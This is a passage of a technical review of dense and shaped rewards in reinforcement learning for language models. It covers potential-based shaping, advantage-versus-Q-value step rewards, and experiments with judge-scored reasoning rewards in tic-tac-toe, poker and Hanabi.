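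They also found that increasing the number of continuations from one to three to nine raised accuracy and reduced total training time, the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found between k = 1 and k = 4. One possible reason is that VinePPO computes the whole advantage from sampled success rates, so noise in them matters more than when they only adjust a GRPO advantage. The variant with segment credit only and four steps per batch is Singh and colleagues' adaptation of VinePPO. Because it cuts at five fixed positions instead of at every reasoning step, and uses four continuations instead of nine, its deficit of 1.1 points doesn't refute the original result.

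Other dense signals need no continuations, which makes a net saving more plausible. Tao and colleagues score all the turns of a search in one batched forward pass through a frozen model, and their larger model did better after 160 updates than outcome-only training did after 200. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gets a reward for every token from a second model trained only on whether final answers are right. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this model scores each batch in a forward pass. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also reports faster improvement for models that act over many steps. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), dense rewards calculated from gradients matched GRPO's performance on two medical benchmarks with 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps.

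The figures from Tao and colleagues and from *Grad2Reward* count updates, not hours. Cutting the number of steps 1.7-fold still saves time if each step takes less than 1.7 times as long. If the overhead were about 24%, as with Singh and colleagues' critic, training would still be roughly 1.4 times faster. Some methods also require computation outside the training loop. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) add a measure of progress to the outcome reward, but need a trained verifier to estimate it.

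A dense reward that takes little compute can still harm training. In another three-seed pilot, Singh and colleagues followed the method in *DeepSeekMath* and rewarded each step with scores from a frozen 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Accuracy collapsed to 4.3%, and adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. When they used the same model only as a baseline for the outcome reward, accuracy was within about 0.2 points of plain GRPO. As a baseline, the scores could reduce noise without changing the goal of training.

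### Longer episodes and larger models

Singh and colleagues trained small models on short solutions, with budgets of 8 to 35 million generated tokens. Models larger than 4 billion parameters, solutions longer than 768 tokens and tasks other than mathematics remain untested at equal compute. The equal-time results also depend on hardware, because the relative speed of generation and updating varies between machines. Only the three-seed pilot with the process reward model graded the written reasoning itself, as the judge does in He and colleagues' games.

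Dense rewards could help more in longer episodes, such as long games or web searches, than in a six-segment mathematics solution. Under Pernot and Retault's formula, exact credit improves the signal-to-noise ratio by at most a factor of √6, or about 2.4, when one segment in six is decisive, and by at most a factor of about 7 when one turn in 50 is decisive.

But sampled continuations also take more compute as episodes get longer. Finishing a 20-turn game four times from every turn means playing about 40 extra games for each game in the training batch, so about 98% of the generated tokens would be in continuations. If the opponent is also a language model, generating its moves takes compute too. The compute for a scorer that reads each turn once grows only in proportion to the length of the game.

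## When a reasoning reward changes which policy is best

Adding a reasoning score to the reward could favour a policy that wins less often, even if computing the score took no compute. The score changes the objective, so even an exact gradient of the new reward is not the gradient of the win rate. This bias differs from the one in GRPO's group mean, which is an error in estimating the win rate's gradient.

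### Training for J + ωC

Let J be the true objective, here the win rate, and let C be the expected total of the reasoning scores over a game. Suppose training credits each turn with the return plus ω times all the reasoning scores from that turn on. Before any normalisation, the expected update is then

∇J + ω∇C = ∇(J + ωC)

so training raises J + ωC instead of J.

Suppose policy A wins 60% of its games with a reasoning score of 0.5, and policy B wins 50% with a score of 0.9. Under the combined reward, A is worth 0.6 + 0.5ω and B is worth 0.5 + 0.9ω. At ω = 0.1, A leads 0.65 to 0.59. At ω = 0.5, B leads 0.95 to 0.85. They tie at ω = 0.25, which is the gap in win rate (0.1) divided by the gap in reasoning score (0.4). Above 0.25, B is the better policy under the combined reward, and collecting more games only makes training more certain to select it.

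The threshold depends on which other policies the model could learn. A policy that wins 59% of its games with a score of 0.9 would overtake A at a weight of just 0.025, but this would lower the win rate by only one percentage point. Larger losses in win rate require larger weights. If the total reasoning score always lies between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises J + ωC can fall short of the best win rate by at most ω, or ten percentage points at a weight of 0.1. If each of 20 turns has its own score between 0 and 1, the limit is 20 times higher, so a weight of 0.1 no longer rules out any loss in win rate.

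The change can also be gradual. Suppose the policy can reach any reasoning score q between 0 and 1, and its win rate is 0.6 − (q − 0.5)². The combined reward is highest at q = 0.5 + ω/2, where the win rate is ω²/4 below its maximum. That is a quarter of a percentage point at ω = 0.1 and about six points at ω = 0.5. A small weight therefore lowers the win rate very little here, and the steadier signal might well justify the loss.

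Which policy is best under a reward does not determine how fast training improves the policy. A run that stops early may reach a higher win rate with the combined reward than with the return alone, even if the combined reward would eventually lead to a worse policy.

### Baselines and potential differences

Whether a dense estimate changes the best policy depends on how it enters the update. An estimate used as a baseline doesn't change the best policy at any weight, as long as it uses only text that came before the output receiving the credit. A judge's score for the reasoning on turn 3 can therefore be a baseline for turn 4, or for the move that follows that reasoning, but not for the reasoning itself. Giving the baseline too large a weight only adds noise to the update.

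A designer can also reward changes in the estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. They give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add an extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a game of T turns, starting in s₀ and ending in s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

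[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ(s_T) is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The policy doesn't affect s₀, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the whole ranking of policies also stays the same.

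In a three-turn game without a discount, with potentials of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 before the three turns and 0 at the end, the extra rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.7. They add up to −0.5 whether the model wins or loses. The −0.7 cancels the net gain of 0.2 from the first two turns and subtracts the starting potential of 0.5, though it can look like an unfair penalty for the last turn.

Suppose the designer uses a judge's score for the finished transcript as the last potential instead of setting it to zero. The extra rewards then add up to that score minus 0.5, so they become an ordinary reasoning bonus again, and the policy gets more reward by ending with text that the judge scores highly. Without a discount, the designer can avoid this by giving all endings the same potential, but with a discount that potential has to be zero, because otherwise the total depends on how long the episode lasts. The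 mistake is easy to make, and the training method PROBE-RPO, for example, does not meet the condition.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every step in a loop can earn something, but looping cannot raise the total. This corrects a summary people sometimes give of the result, that going round in a loop earns no extra reward. For example, if γ is 0.9 and every situation in the loop has a potential of −10, each step earns −9 + 10 = 1. Looping forever then earns a discounted total of 10, the same as going straight to an ending with potential 0.

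Multiplying a potential by ω gives another potential, so no weight can change the best policy. The weight can still affect learning in practice, but apparently less than with other rewards. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms barely sped up learning, but that learning was much less sensitive to their scale than to the scale of standard shaping rewards.

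This guarantee also limits what a potential can do. Without a discount, the extra rewards from turn t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), which depends only on what came before that turn. For an algorithm that credits each turn with all later rewards, the potential therefore acts only as a baseline. In GRPO with one score per output, it has no effect, because every output for the same prompt gets the same extra total and subtracting the group mean removes it. A judge's score for the transcript so far is a valid potential, but used this way it gives the model no net reward for reasoning well.

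*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any extra reward for transitions that lacks the potential form may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a reasoning bonus can be harmless in a particular game, but showing this requires facts about that game. Another option is to phase out the bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm called PIES that shrinks the extra reward during training, so that the original best policy is the best again by the end.

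### A bonus that rewards going in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives the classic example of a bonus that produces unintended behaviour. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

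Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives a simpler version. A bicycle moves left or right along a row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end adds 100. A bonus of 3 for every move to the right raises the reward for that move to 2, while a move to the left still has a reward of −1. A round trip therefore earns 1, and if there is no limit on the number of moves, the bicycle can always earn more by delaying the goal. Subtracting another 3 for every move to the left turns the bonus into a potential difference. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, as it was before the bonus.

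Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that are not potential differences. A reasoning bonus on every turn creates a similar incentive to stall. If a judge scores each turn 0.9 and ω is 0.1, prolonging a game by 15 turns earns an extra 1.35, more than the reward for winning.

### Recovering step rewards from results

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study whether the value of individual steps can be inferred from final results. They assume that the return is a sum of unknown step rewards and that a fixed dataset records only each episode's total. Their method fits a step-reward function so that its sum over each episode is as close as possible to the recorded total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

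They prove a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value that the fitted rewards give a policy differs from its true value by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(c × log(N/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, and N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The *coverage ratio* c is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often the policy under evaluation reaches a situation and takes an action there and how often the policy that collected the data does the same. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the error limit, while going from 5 steps to 20 makes it eight times larger.

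Surprisingly, c refers to single steps, not whole episodes. Suppose that at each of 20 steps a policy always takes an action that the data-collecting policy took half the time, and that these actions do not affect which situations come next. Then c is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence of actions is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Jia and colleagues show that, in situations that are common in the data, errors in the fitted step rewards can't cancel out in the recorded episodes and then reappear on a large scale when a new policy combines the steps differently. Such errors are why the larger ratio might seem necessary. Many beginnings lead into a common situation, and many endings follow it. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if the beginnings all have nearly the same error and the endings do too. New combinations therefore also have small errors.

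Language models mostly lose this benefit because their situation includes all the text so far, which means two different beginnings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that c then becomes essentially the ratio for the whole text. Data with true step rewards would have the same coverage problem, so in this analysis learning from results is still not much worse than learning from step labels, but the guarantee is weak for both. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas the training methods here generate new text as the policy changes, a case Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

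### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

If a trainer can restart from any point in a solution, it can compute step rewards more directly by sampling continuations. Let μ be the reference policy that writes them. The *Q-value* of a step, Q^μ(s, a), is μ's chance of success after that step, and V^μ(s) is its chance before it. The advantage, A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s), is the change in that chance.

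Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any reference policy, even a terrible one, are valid step rewards. A policy π that receives A^μ at every step collects an expected total of

J(π) − J(μ)

Each advantage is a change in μ's chance of success, so over a written solution the advantages telescope, as before, to the final result minus μ's chance at the start. Adding ω times these advantages to the outcome reward gives an expected total of (1 + ω)J(π) − ωJ(μ). Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy with the highest J also has the highest total at every positive ω.

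Q-values do not have this property. Jia and colleagues give a counterexample that works as a two-turn game. The model picks a bold or a safe plan on the first turn, then finishes it well or badly on the second. The reference policy μ picks the bold plan and always finishes it badly, so it never wins. If it had to continue from the safe plan, it would win half the time.

| Plan and finish | Chance of winning | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
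|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Bold, finished badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Safe, finished well | 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |
| Safe, finished badly | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The advantages add up to the true chance of winning in every row. The Q-values have the highest total for the safe plan, so a model trained on them wins two thirds of its games when it could win them all. The Q-values count the safe plan's chance of winning twice, once when the model picks the plan and again when the model finishes it.

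Rewarding each step with its Q-value counts the same expected future success once per step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues report that training on Q-values from strong reference models produced policies that only rephrased the question. A strong model can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so the rephrasing gets a high Q-value, although its advantage is about zero.

The choice between Q^μ and A^μ matters less if the credit for a step contains only that step's own score. The two then differ by V^μ(s), which is a baseline. Setlur and colleagues note that this difference cancels exactly in an idealised update that considers every possible step. A real run samples only a few steps from each state, so the difference cancels only on average.

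### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues call the reference policy a *prover* and the change in its chance of success *progress*. Their method gives each step the credit

Q^π(s, a) + ω × A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover, and ω is the dense weight, which they write as α. The Q^π term is the policy's own chance of getting the right answer after the step.

When the policy is its own prover, the credit after subtracting a baseline is 1 + ω times the policy's own advantage, so the expected update is larger but has the same direction. Setlur and colleagues put VinePPO, which samples continuations from the current policy, in this category. Those continuations can make the update less noisy, but they don't change its expected direction. A different prover can change it. Suppose the policy writes a good first step for a problem it never finishes. Its own chance of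 success is about zero before and after that step, but the step raises the chance of success for a prover that sometimes finishes the problem.

The prover shouldn't be too strong, though. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and keep the best attempt, which turns a success rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, so its progress is 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance goes from 0.34 to 0.76, and the progress is 0.42. With K = 32, it goes from 0.97 to nearly 1, and the progress is only 0.03. A very strong prover can succeed after almost any step and a very weak one fails after every step, so both hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones.

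Setlur and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the policy might take, and falls when the prover ranks those steps in the opposite order to the policy. The proof assumes exact values and small updates. The result holds for a larger dense weight only if the learning rate is smaller, so raising the weight indefinitely doesn't help.

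The experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics. Adding the progress reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over the outcome reward alone, and the smaller model reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The policy overtook the fixed provers within a few updates, but the progress reward continued to help. For both policies, the 2-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 9-billion-parameter one.

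The saving in iterations doesn't include the compute needed to prepare the reward. A separate 9-billion-parameter verifier estimated progress. Its training data covered over 300,000 partial solutions for each starting model, with the success rate of each solution estimated from 20 continuations. This requires about six million continuations per starting model before reinforcement learning begins.

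Setlur and colleagues chose the dense weight by testing values on held-out problems. They also used the formula to decide which partial solutions to keep in a search that involved no training.

| Use | Model size | Best weight | Weights that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2 billion | 5.0 | most from 0.5 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9 billion | 3.0 | most from 0.5 to 6.0 |
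| Search | 2 and 9 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Search | 27 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The best weight for the 2-billion-parameter model was ten times higher in training than in search, so a weight that works for one can be far from the best value for the other.

Jia and colleagues' theorem about advantages applies to a policy that maximises the total advantage over an episode. They present it as a guarantee for the method in *Rewarding Progress*, but that method's update credits each step only with its own advantage, so the theorem doesn't quite apply. In the two-turn game, suppose a policy already finishes both plans well. Its first turn gets a credit of 1 + 0 × ω for the bold plan and 0.67 + 0.5 × ω for the safe one. When the weight ω is above about 0.67, training favours the safe plan, which wins a third less often.

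Counting the later advantages too would fix this, since the bold plan would then be ahead at every weight. But the progress term would then have the same expected gradient as the outcome reward, up to scale, so the prover would not change the direction of the expected update. The prover can guide the policy only because the method gives up the guarantee. Weights of 3 and 5 are well above the point where the two-turn game favors the wrong plan. The evidence for using them is the measured accuracy on mathematics problems, where the provers presumably seldom misjudge a step as badly as in the game.

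### Guarantees when the estimate is wrong

All real estimates contain errors, and some of the guarantees do not depend on accuracy at all.

| How training uses the estimate | If it is exact | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As a baseline | Expected update unchanged | Still unchanged, perhaps noisier |
| As a potential difference, with equal potentials at all endings and credit for all later rewards | Best policy unchanged | Still unchanged |
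| As advantages added up over the episode | Best policy unchanged | Loss depends on the error |
| As progress, credited to its own step only | No general guarantee | No general guarantee |
| As a reasoning bonus | No general guarantee | No general guarantee |

Even random numbers would work as potentials, provided the number assigned to the situation after one turn is reused at the start of the next. If a judge rescores the same text and gives it a different number, the terms no longer cancel exactly.

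A network that predicts advantages directly has no such cancellation. Let e be the typical (root-mean-square) error of its predictions. Jia and colleagues show that a policy which maximises the predicted total falls short of the best policy by at most

2H × √c × e

where c is again a coverage ratio, now for the worst case over all policies. With 20 steps, a ratio of 4 and an error of just 0.01, the limit is 2 × 20 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points of win rate. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller, but the theorem can't rule out a bad result even with quite accurate predictions.

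Keeping the true outcome in the reward helps by lowering the limit. If the predicted advantages have weight ω and the outcome has weight 1, the same argument gives a limit ω/(1 + ω) times as large. At ω = 0.25, it drops from 80 points to 16.

A better approach is to train the network to predict the chance of success, use the differences between successive predictions as rewards, and replace the last prediction with the actual result. Errors in the intermediate predictions then cancel when the rewards are summed, whatever their size. The verifier in *Rewarding Progress* predicts chances of success, but its errors don't cancel this way because the method doesn't credit a step with the rewards of later steps. Setlur and colleagues list the verifier's errors as a limitation and suggest sampling continuations from the prover during training instead. This would avoid the errors of a trained verifier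 but would again require generating continuations in every update.

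## Game experiments with reasoning rewards

A bonus for reasoning that is judged to be good comes with no general guarantee about which policy is best, so only experiments can show whether it helps a model win. He et al. tested three values of ω in one game, using Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

The experiments used three two-player games. In tic-tac-toe, both players can see the full state of the game. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and there is one round of betting. MiniHanabi is a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and need hints from their partner to play them in the right order. The pair earns 1 point for each card played correctly, up to 4. Each player role has its own model, which learns only from its own turns.

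### What the judge compares

On each turn, the model reasons freely and then fills in four fields: what the opponent intended last turn, which move the opponent now expects from the model, what the model itself intends, and which move the model expects from the opponent next. In MiniHanabi, the "opponent" is the model's partner.

Both players fill in the same fields, so one player's text can be used as the reference for grading the other's. The judge, the original Qwen3-4B with a separate prompt, makes three comparisons and scores each from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example from tic-tac-toe.

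| What the model wrote | What the judge compares it with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent wanted to block my diagonal | The intention the opponent wrote down last turn: stop the diagonal | 0.9 |
| The opponent expects me to take the right edge | The move the opponent predicted last turn: the top corner | 0.2 |
| The opponent will play bottom left next | The opponent's actual next move: bottom left | 1.0 |

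The reasoning score for the turn is the average, 0.7. The judge receives the rules and the two short texts, but not the position. The score therefore measures how well the model understands its opponent, and a model can score perfectly while choosing a losing square. The remaining field, the model's own intention, does not count towards its score and serves only as a reference for scoring the opponent's next turn.

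Because the judge is a small model, He and colleagues checked it against larger ones. In the example they print, six models, including the original judge, scored how well "Prevent opponent's diagonal" matches a stated plan to block the diagonal. All the scores fell between 0.85 and 1.00. This suggests that the judges agree on easy matches, but it doesn't show how well they agree on partial ones.

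### The two advantages and their sum

Some positions make the opponent easy to read, so a score of 0.7 means little by itself. To get a baseline, the policy writes several versions of the same turn, which He and colleagues call *micro-rollouts*. These stop at the end of the turn, so they take far less computation than extra games. The reasoning advantage is calculated by applying the GRPO formula to the scores of these versions. The main experiments use two versions per turn, so normalising preserves which one scored higher but not by how much. Larger groups brought little further improvement and soon required much more computation.

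The return advantage comes from the whole batch of games:

A_return = R_t − average return over all turns played in that role

Here R_t is the return from turn t. This part follows *MARSHAL* (2025), a self-play method that is also one of the baselines. He et al. do not divide the return advantage by a standard deviation.

In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the average return in the batch is 0.3, a win has a return advantage of 0.7. At ω = 0.2, the weight in the main experiments, the combined advantage is 0.9 if the turn has the better reasoning of the two versions and 0.5 if it has the worse. In a lost game, the same calculation gives −1.1 and −1.5. At this weight, the reasoning score changes how strongly training reinforces or discourages a turn, but training still discourages turns from lost games.

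The reward also adds 0.05 for correct formatting, subtracts up to 0.5 for long responses, and subtracts 10 for an illegal move, which ends the game.

The scoring could distort the comparison between versions of a turn, because the judge checks every version's prediction against the opponent's one actual reply, even if that version made a different move. Suppose the model played a corner and the opponent replied in the centre. If another version takes the centre and correctly predicts how the opponent would respond, the judge still marks the prediction wrong because it doesn't match the reply to the corner move. If the played turn is one of the two versions, it will tend to win simply because it was played, and training will then favour repeating it.

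### Why later scores do not count

Returns accumulate over the rest of the game, but each reasoning score counts only for its own turn. He and colleagues argue that good reasoning later doesn't show that the current turn was good, so adding up future scores would introduce bias.

Their choice also removes most of the incentive to steer the game towards positions where the opponent is easy to predict. Suppose four more turns will follow the current one, and the model can choose a quiet move or a forcing one. The quiet move wins 60% of the time and leads to reasoning scores of about 0.5 on each later turn. The forcing move wins 55% of the time, but it makes the opponent so predictable that later scores are about 0.9. If training credited all later scores, without normalising them, the two moves would be worth

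quiet: 0.6 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.0

forcing: 0.55 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.27

at ω = 0.2, and training would favour the move that wins less often. When only the current turn's score counts, the quiet move stays ahead unless the forcing move raises that score by more than 0.25.

That is still possible, because the third comparison concerns the opponent's next move. A threat to complete a line leaves the opponent with one sensible reply, which is easy to predict. The opponent wrote the other two answer keys before the turn began, so the current move can't affect them. The choice of move can therefore change the average score by at most a third, though normalising over two versions can magnify a smaller gap.

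This remaining incentive may be harmless in the games He and colleagues chose. In tic-tac-toe, forcing moves are often strong, and in MiniHanabi a hint that makes the partner's next move obvious is usually a good hint. The incentive could matter more in games where a quiet or ambiguous move is best.

Crediting each turn with only its own reasoning score also removes the incentive to stall, since a longer game adds nothing to the scores of turns already played. But training then no longer maximises any simple combination of win rate and total reasoning score, so the earlier calculation of the best policy under J + ωC does not directly apply.

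### Three weights in MiniHanabi

He and colleagues chose ω = 0.2 after trying three values in MiniHanabi. The returns below come from their training curves.

| ω | Best return | Final return | Fall from best to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.188 | 2.150 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 2.384 | 2.367 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 2.320 | 1.812 | 0.508 |

A weight of ω = 0.2 gives the highest figure in both columns. At its best, the run with 0.3 was only 0.064 behind the run with 0.2, and it was ahead of the run with 0.1. By the end, it was 0.555 behind the run with 0.2 and well behind the run with 0.1. So with the largest weight, the model learned to play about as well as it did with 0.2, but then lost much of what it had gained.

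He and colleagues attribute this to the policy overemphasizing matching the opponent's immediate reasoning at the expense of long-term strategy. The numbers in the table fit this explanation but don't test it. Reasoning scores that rose as returns fell would support it, but the paper doesn't report the scores alongside the returns.

Illegal moves could also explain the fall of 0.508. If the plotted returns include the penalty of 10 for an illegal move, about five more illegal moves per 100 games would produce the whole fall. In that case, the model might have become less reliable at following the rules rather than worse at cooperating.

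The table gives one best return and one final return per weight, without error bars. The best return is the highest point of a noisy curve, so it is probably high partly by chance, and the final return is a single point that could be low by chance. The runs with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 ended within 0.04 of their best returns, which suggests that a fall of 0.5 is more than ordinary fluctuation, though it may still be chance in a single run. The gap of about 0.2 between the returns for the two smaller weights is harder to judge.

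Early stopping also makes it unclear how much ω = 0.3 would hurt performance in practice. In the main experiments, He and colleagues tested the policy against a fixed opponent every ten steps and stopped training when its performance levelled off or began to drop. A run with ω = 0.3 that stopped near its peak would have performed almost as well as one with ω = 0.2. A designer who can measure the true objective during training can therefore tolerate a larger weight than one who has to train for a fixed time.

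The sweep tested only three weights in one game. It supports 0.2 as a reasonable weight for MiniHanabi with this judge and this way of scaling the two terms. It doesn't show where between 0.2 and 0.3 the problems start, or whether the best weight is the same in Kuhn poker, where rewards range from −2 to 2 and games last only a few turns.

### Training without the reasoning signal, or with raw scores

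The sweep has no run at ω = 0, but He and colleagues ran a similar ablation that kept the four-field prompt and removed the reasoning score from training. In MiniHanabi, this version did not surpass the baselines, while the full method continued to improve. The prompt alone therefore does not explain the gain in that game.

A second ablation used the judge's raw scores as advantages, without normalising them. Training became unstable and performance fell, though not necessarily because the scores were poor. Raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so without a baseline they reinforce even badly reasoned turns, which makes the updates noisier. Normalising also divides the scores by their standard deviation, which changes their size relative to the returns and therefore how much weight ω = 0.2 gives them. The ablation changed both the baseline and the scale, so it can't separate their effects.

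Both results appear only as curves, and only for MiniHanabi, so there is no comparable evidence that the reasoning score caused the gains in the other games.

### Results against MARSHAL and SPIRAL

He and colleagues compared their method with two others that train models of the same size through self-play but do not reward the content of the reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *MARSHAL* adds ways to assign credit across turns and players, and was also meant to do more than win games. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that it produced gains of up to 28.1% on test games, and of up to 10.0% on AIME mathematics problems when the trained models work together in a multi-agent system.

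The scores below are normalised averages over more than 500 games. Where there are two figures, they are for moving first and moving second, in that order. The tic-tac-toe and Connect Four bots choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. The poker bots play an exact or approximate equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can exploit. The last four rows are games that He and colleagues did not train on.

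| Game | Untrained Qwen3-4B | *SPIRAL* | *MARSHAL* | Strat-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | 65.2 / 69.6 | 70.5 / 69.8 | 73.5 / 81.6 | 90.8 / 81.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | 66.8 / 69.0 | 74.2 / 67.8 | 76.1 / 81.2 | 77.6 / 73.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.7 / 70.2 | 58.0 / 69.4 | 75.1 / 73.9 | 94.0 / 90.5 |
| MiniHanabi | 58.5 | 62.7 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Connect Four, 10 simulations | 63.2 / 57.0 | 68.0 / 60.9 | 67.0 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 70.3 |
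| Connect Four, 100 simulations | 62.8 / 58.4 | 68.7 / 59.2 | 70.7 / 67.0 | 75.9 / 69.3 |
| Leduc poker | 61.4 / 56.2 | 56.2 / 55.9 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 70.1 / 66.6 |
| SimpleHanabi | 55.5 | 55.6 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

The MiniHanabi score of 80.2 is on a different scale from the returns in the weight sweep, which came from training curves with a maximum game reward of 4, and there is no simple conversion between them.

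Strat-Reasoner beats *SPIRAL* in all 14 comparisons and *MARSHAL* in 12. *MARSHAL* wins the other two, by 8.1 points when moving second in tic-tac-toe against the stronger bot and by 2.6 points when moving second in Leduc poker. Leduc poker is slightly larger than Kuhn poker and has a shared card and two betting rounds.

The headline gain of 22.1% is the average relative improvement over the untrained model. Strat-Reasoner scores on average 13.9 points higher than that model but only 4.6 points higher than *MARSHAL*. Three comparisons account for about four fifths of the lead over *MARSHAL*: both roles in Kuhn poker, and moving first in tic-tac-toe against the weaker bot. He and colleagues also used the weaker bot to decide when to stop training on tic-tac-toe, which may have raised Strat-Reasoner's score against it. When moving first, Strat-Reasoner leads *MARSHAL* by 17.3 points against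 the weaker bot but only 1.5 points against the stronger one.

Many of the other leads are small. With 500 games and scores between 0 and 100, the standard error of the difference between two scores could be up to 3.2 points. Half of Strat-Reasoner's 12 leads over *MARSHAL* are smaller than that.

Besides the reasoning reward, the methods differ in how they handle roles. Strat-Reasoner trains a separate model for each role and tests it in that role, whereas *MARSHAL* and *SPIRAL* use one set of parameters for both. Specialising in one role could explain part of Strat-Reasoner's lead, perhaps especially in Kuhn poker, where the best strategies for the two roles differ. An ablation without the reasoning score in Kuhn poker would help to settle this.

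### Rewarding moves with an engine or a solver

A designer can avoid judging text by scoring each move with a strong game program, as *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* does in chess. The study trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama3.1-8B on 19,200 puzzle positions, using either a sparse reward for choosing the best move or a dense reward based on the estimated chance of winning after the move. It tested the models on 10,000 puzzles and gave credit only when a model found every move of the solution.

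The dense reward generally did better. With the sparse reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed to learn at all, as one would expect if they rarely found the best move and most GRPO groups contained only failures.

Even so, accuracy levelled off at about 25 to 30%. The network behind the dense reward solves 95.4% of such puzzles, so an inaccurate reward is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The study points to missing chess knowledge instead. None of the untrained models could work out the board position after a sequence of one to five moves. Two of the models were taught to imitate 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning, but their accuracy levelled off no higher.

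The same study also replaced the win estimate with the move's rank among legal moves. Qwen2.5-7B learned faster at first with ranks, and Llama3.1-8B did better with win estimates throughout training, but the final results were similar. The study never combined the sparse and dense rewards, so its results don't show which ω is best.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in poker in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* Their dense reward uses a solver's *regret* values, which estimate how much better each action would have done than the solver's current mixture of actions. Their sparse reward depends only on the result of the hand. Both versions of their 7-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate expert play and reasoning.

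| Average chips won or lost over 100 games | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −28.8 | −47.9 |
| Imitation, then sparse reward | +10.7 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then dense reward | +17.1 | −9.8 |

In Kuhn poker, both rewards worked. In Leduc poker, the sparse reward left the model worse than before training, while the dense reward reduced its losses. Some of this gap may come from the training opponents, since the model with the dense reward played against a random player and the one with the sparse reward played against a copy of itself.

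### Rewarding an accurate description of the game

In games with images, a model can fail because it misreads the board. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model for describing the current state correctly and predicting the next one. The tasks include Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, where the player must reach a goal without falling into holes.

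A judge compares both descriptions with the simulator's record of the state, which is a more reliable reference than another model's stated intentions. Each correct description earns 0.5, so a turn can earn up to 1 for its reasoning. Solving the task earns a much larger reward, for example 10. At those values, ten turns of accurate descriptions earn as much as solving the task once.

Wang and colleagues also add the reasoning reward to the turn's other rewards before computing advantages with a two-level version of GAE. Depending on the discount and λ, rewards for later descriptions can then raise the credit of earlier moves. The model can therefore learn to steer the game toward higher reasoning rewards, for example by keeping it in positions that are easy to describe. He and colleagues' method mostly avoids this.

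| Task | Without the reasoning reward and new credit assignment | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.74 |
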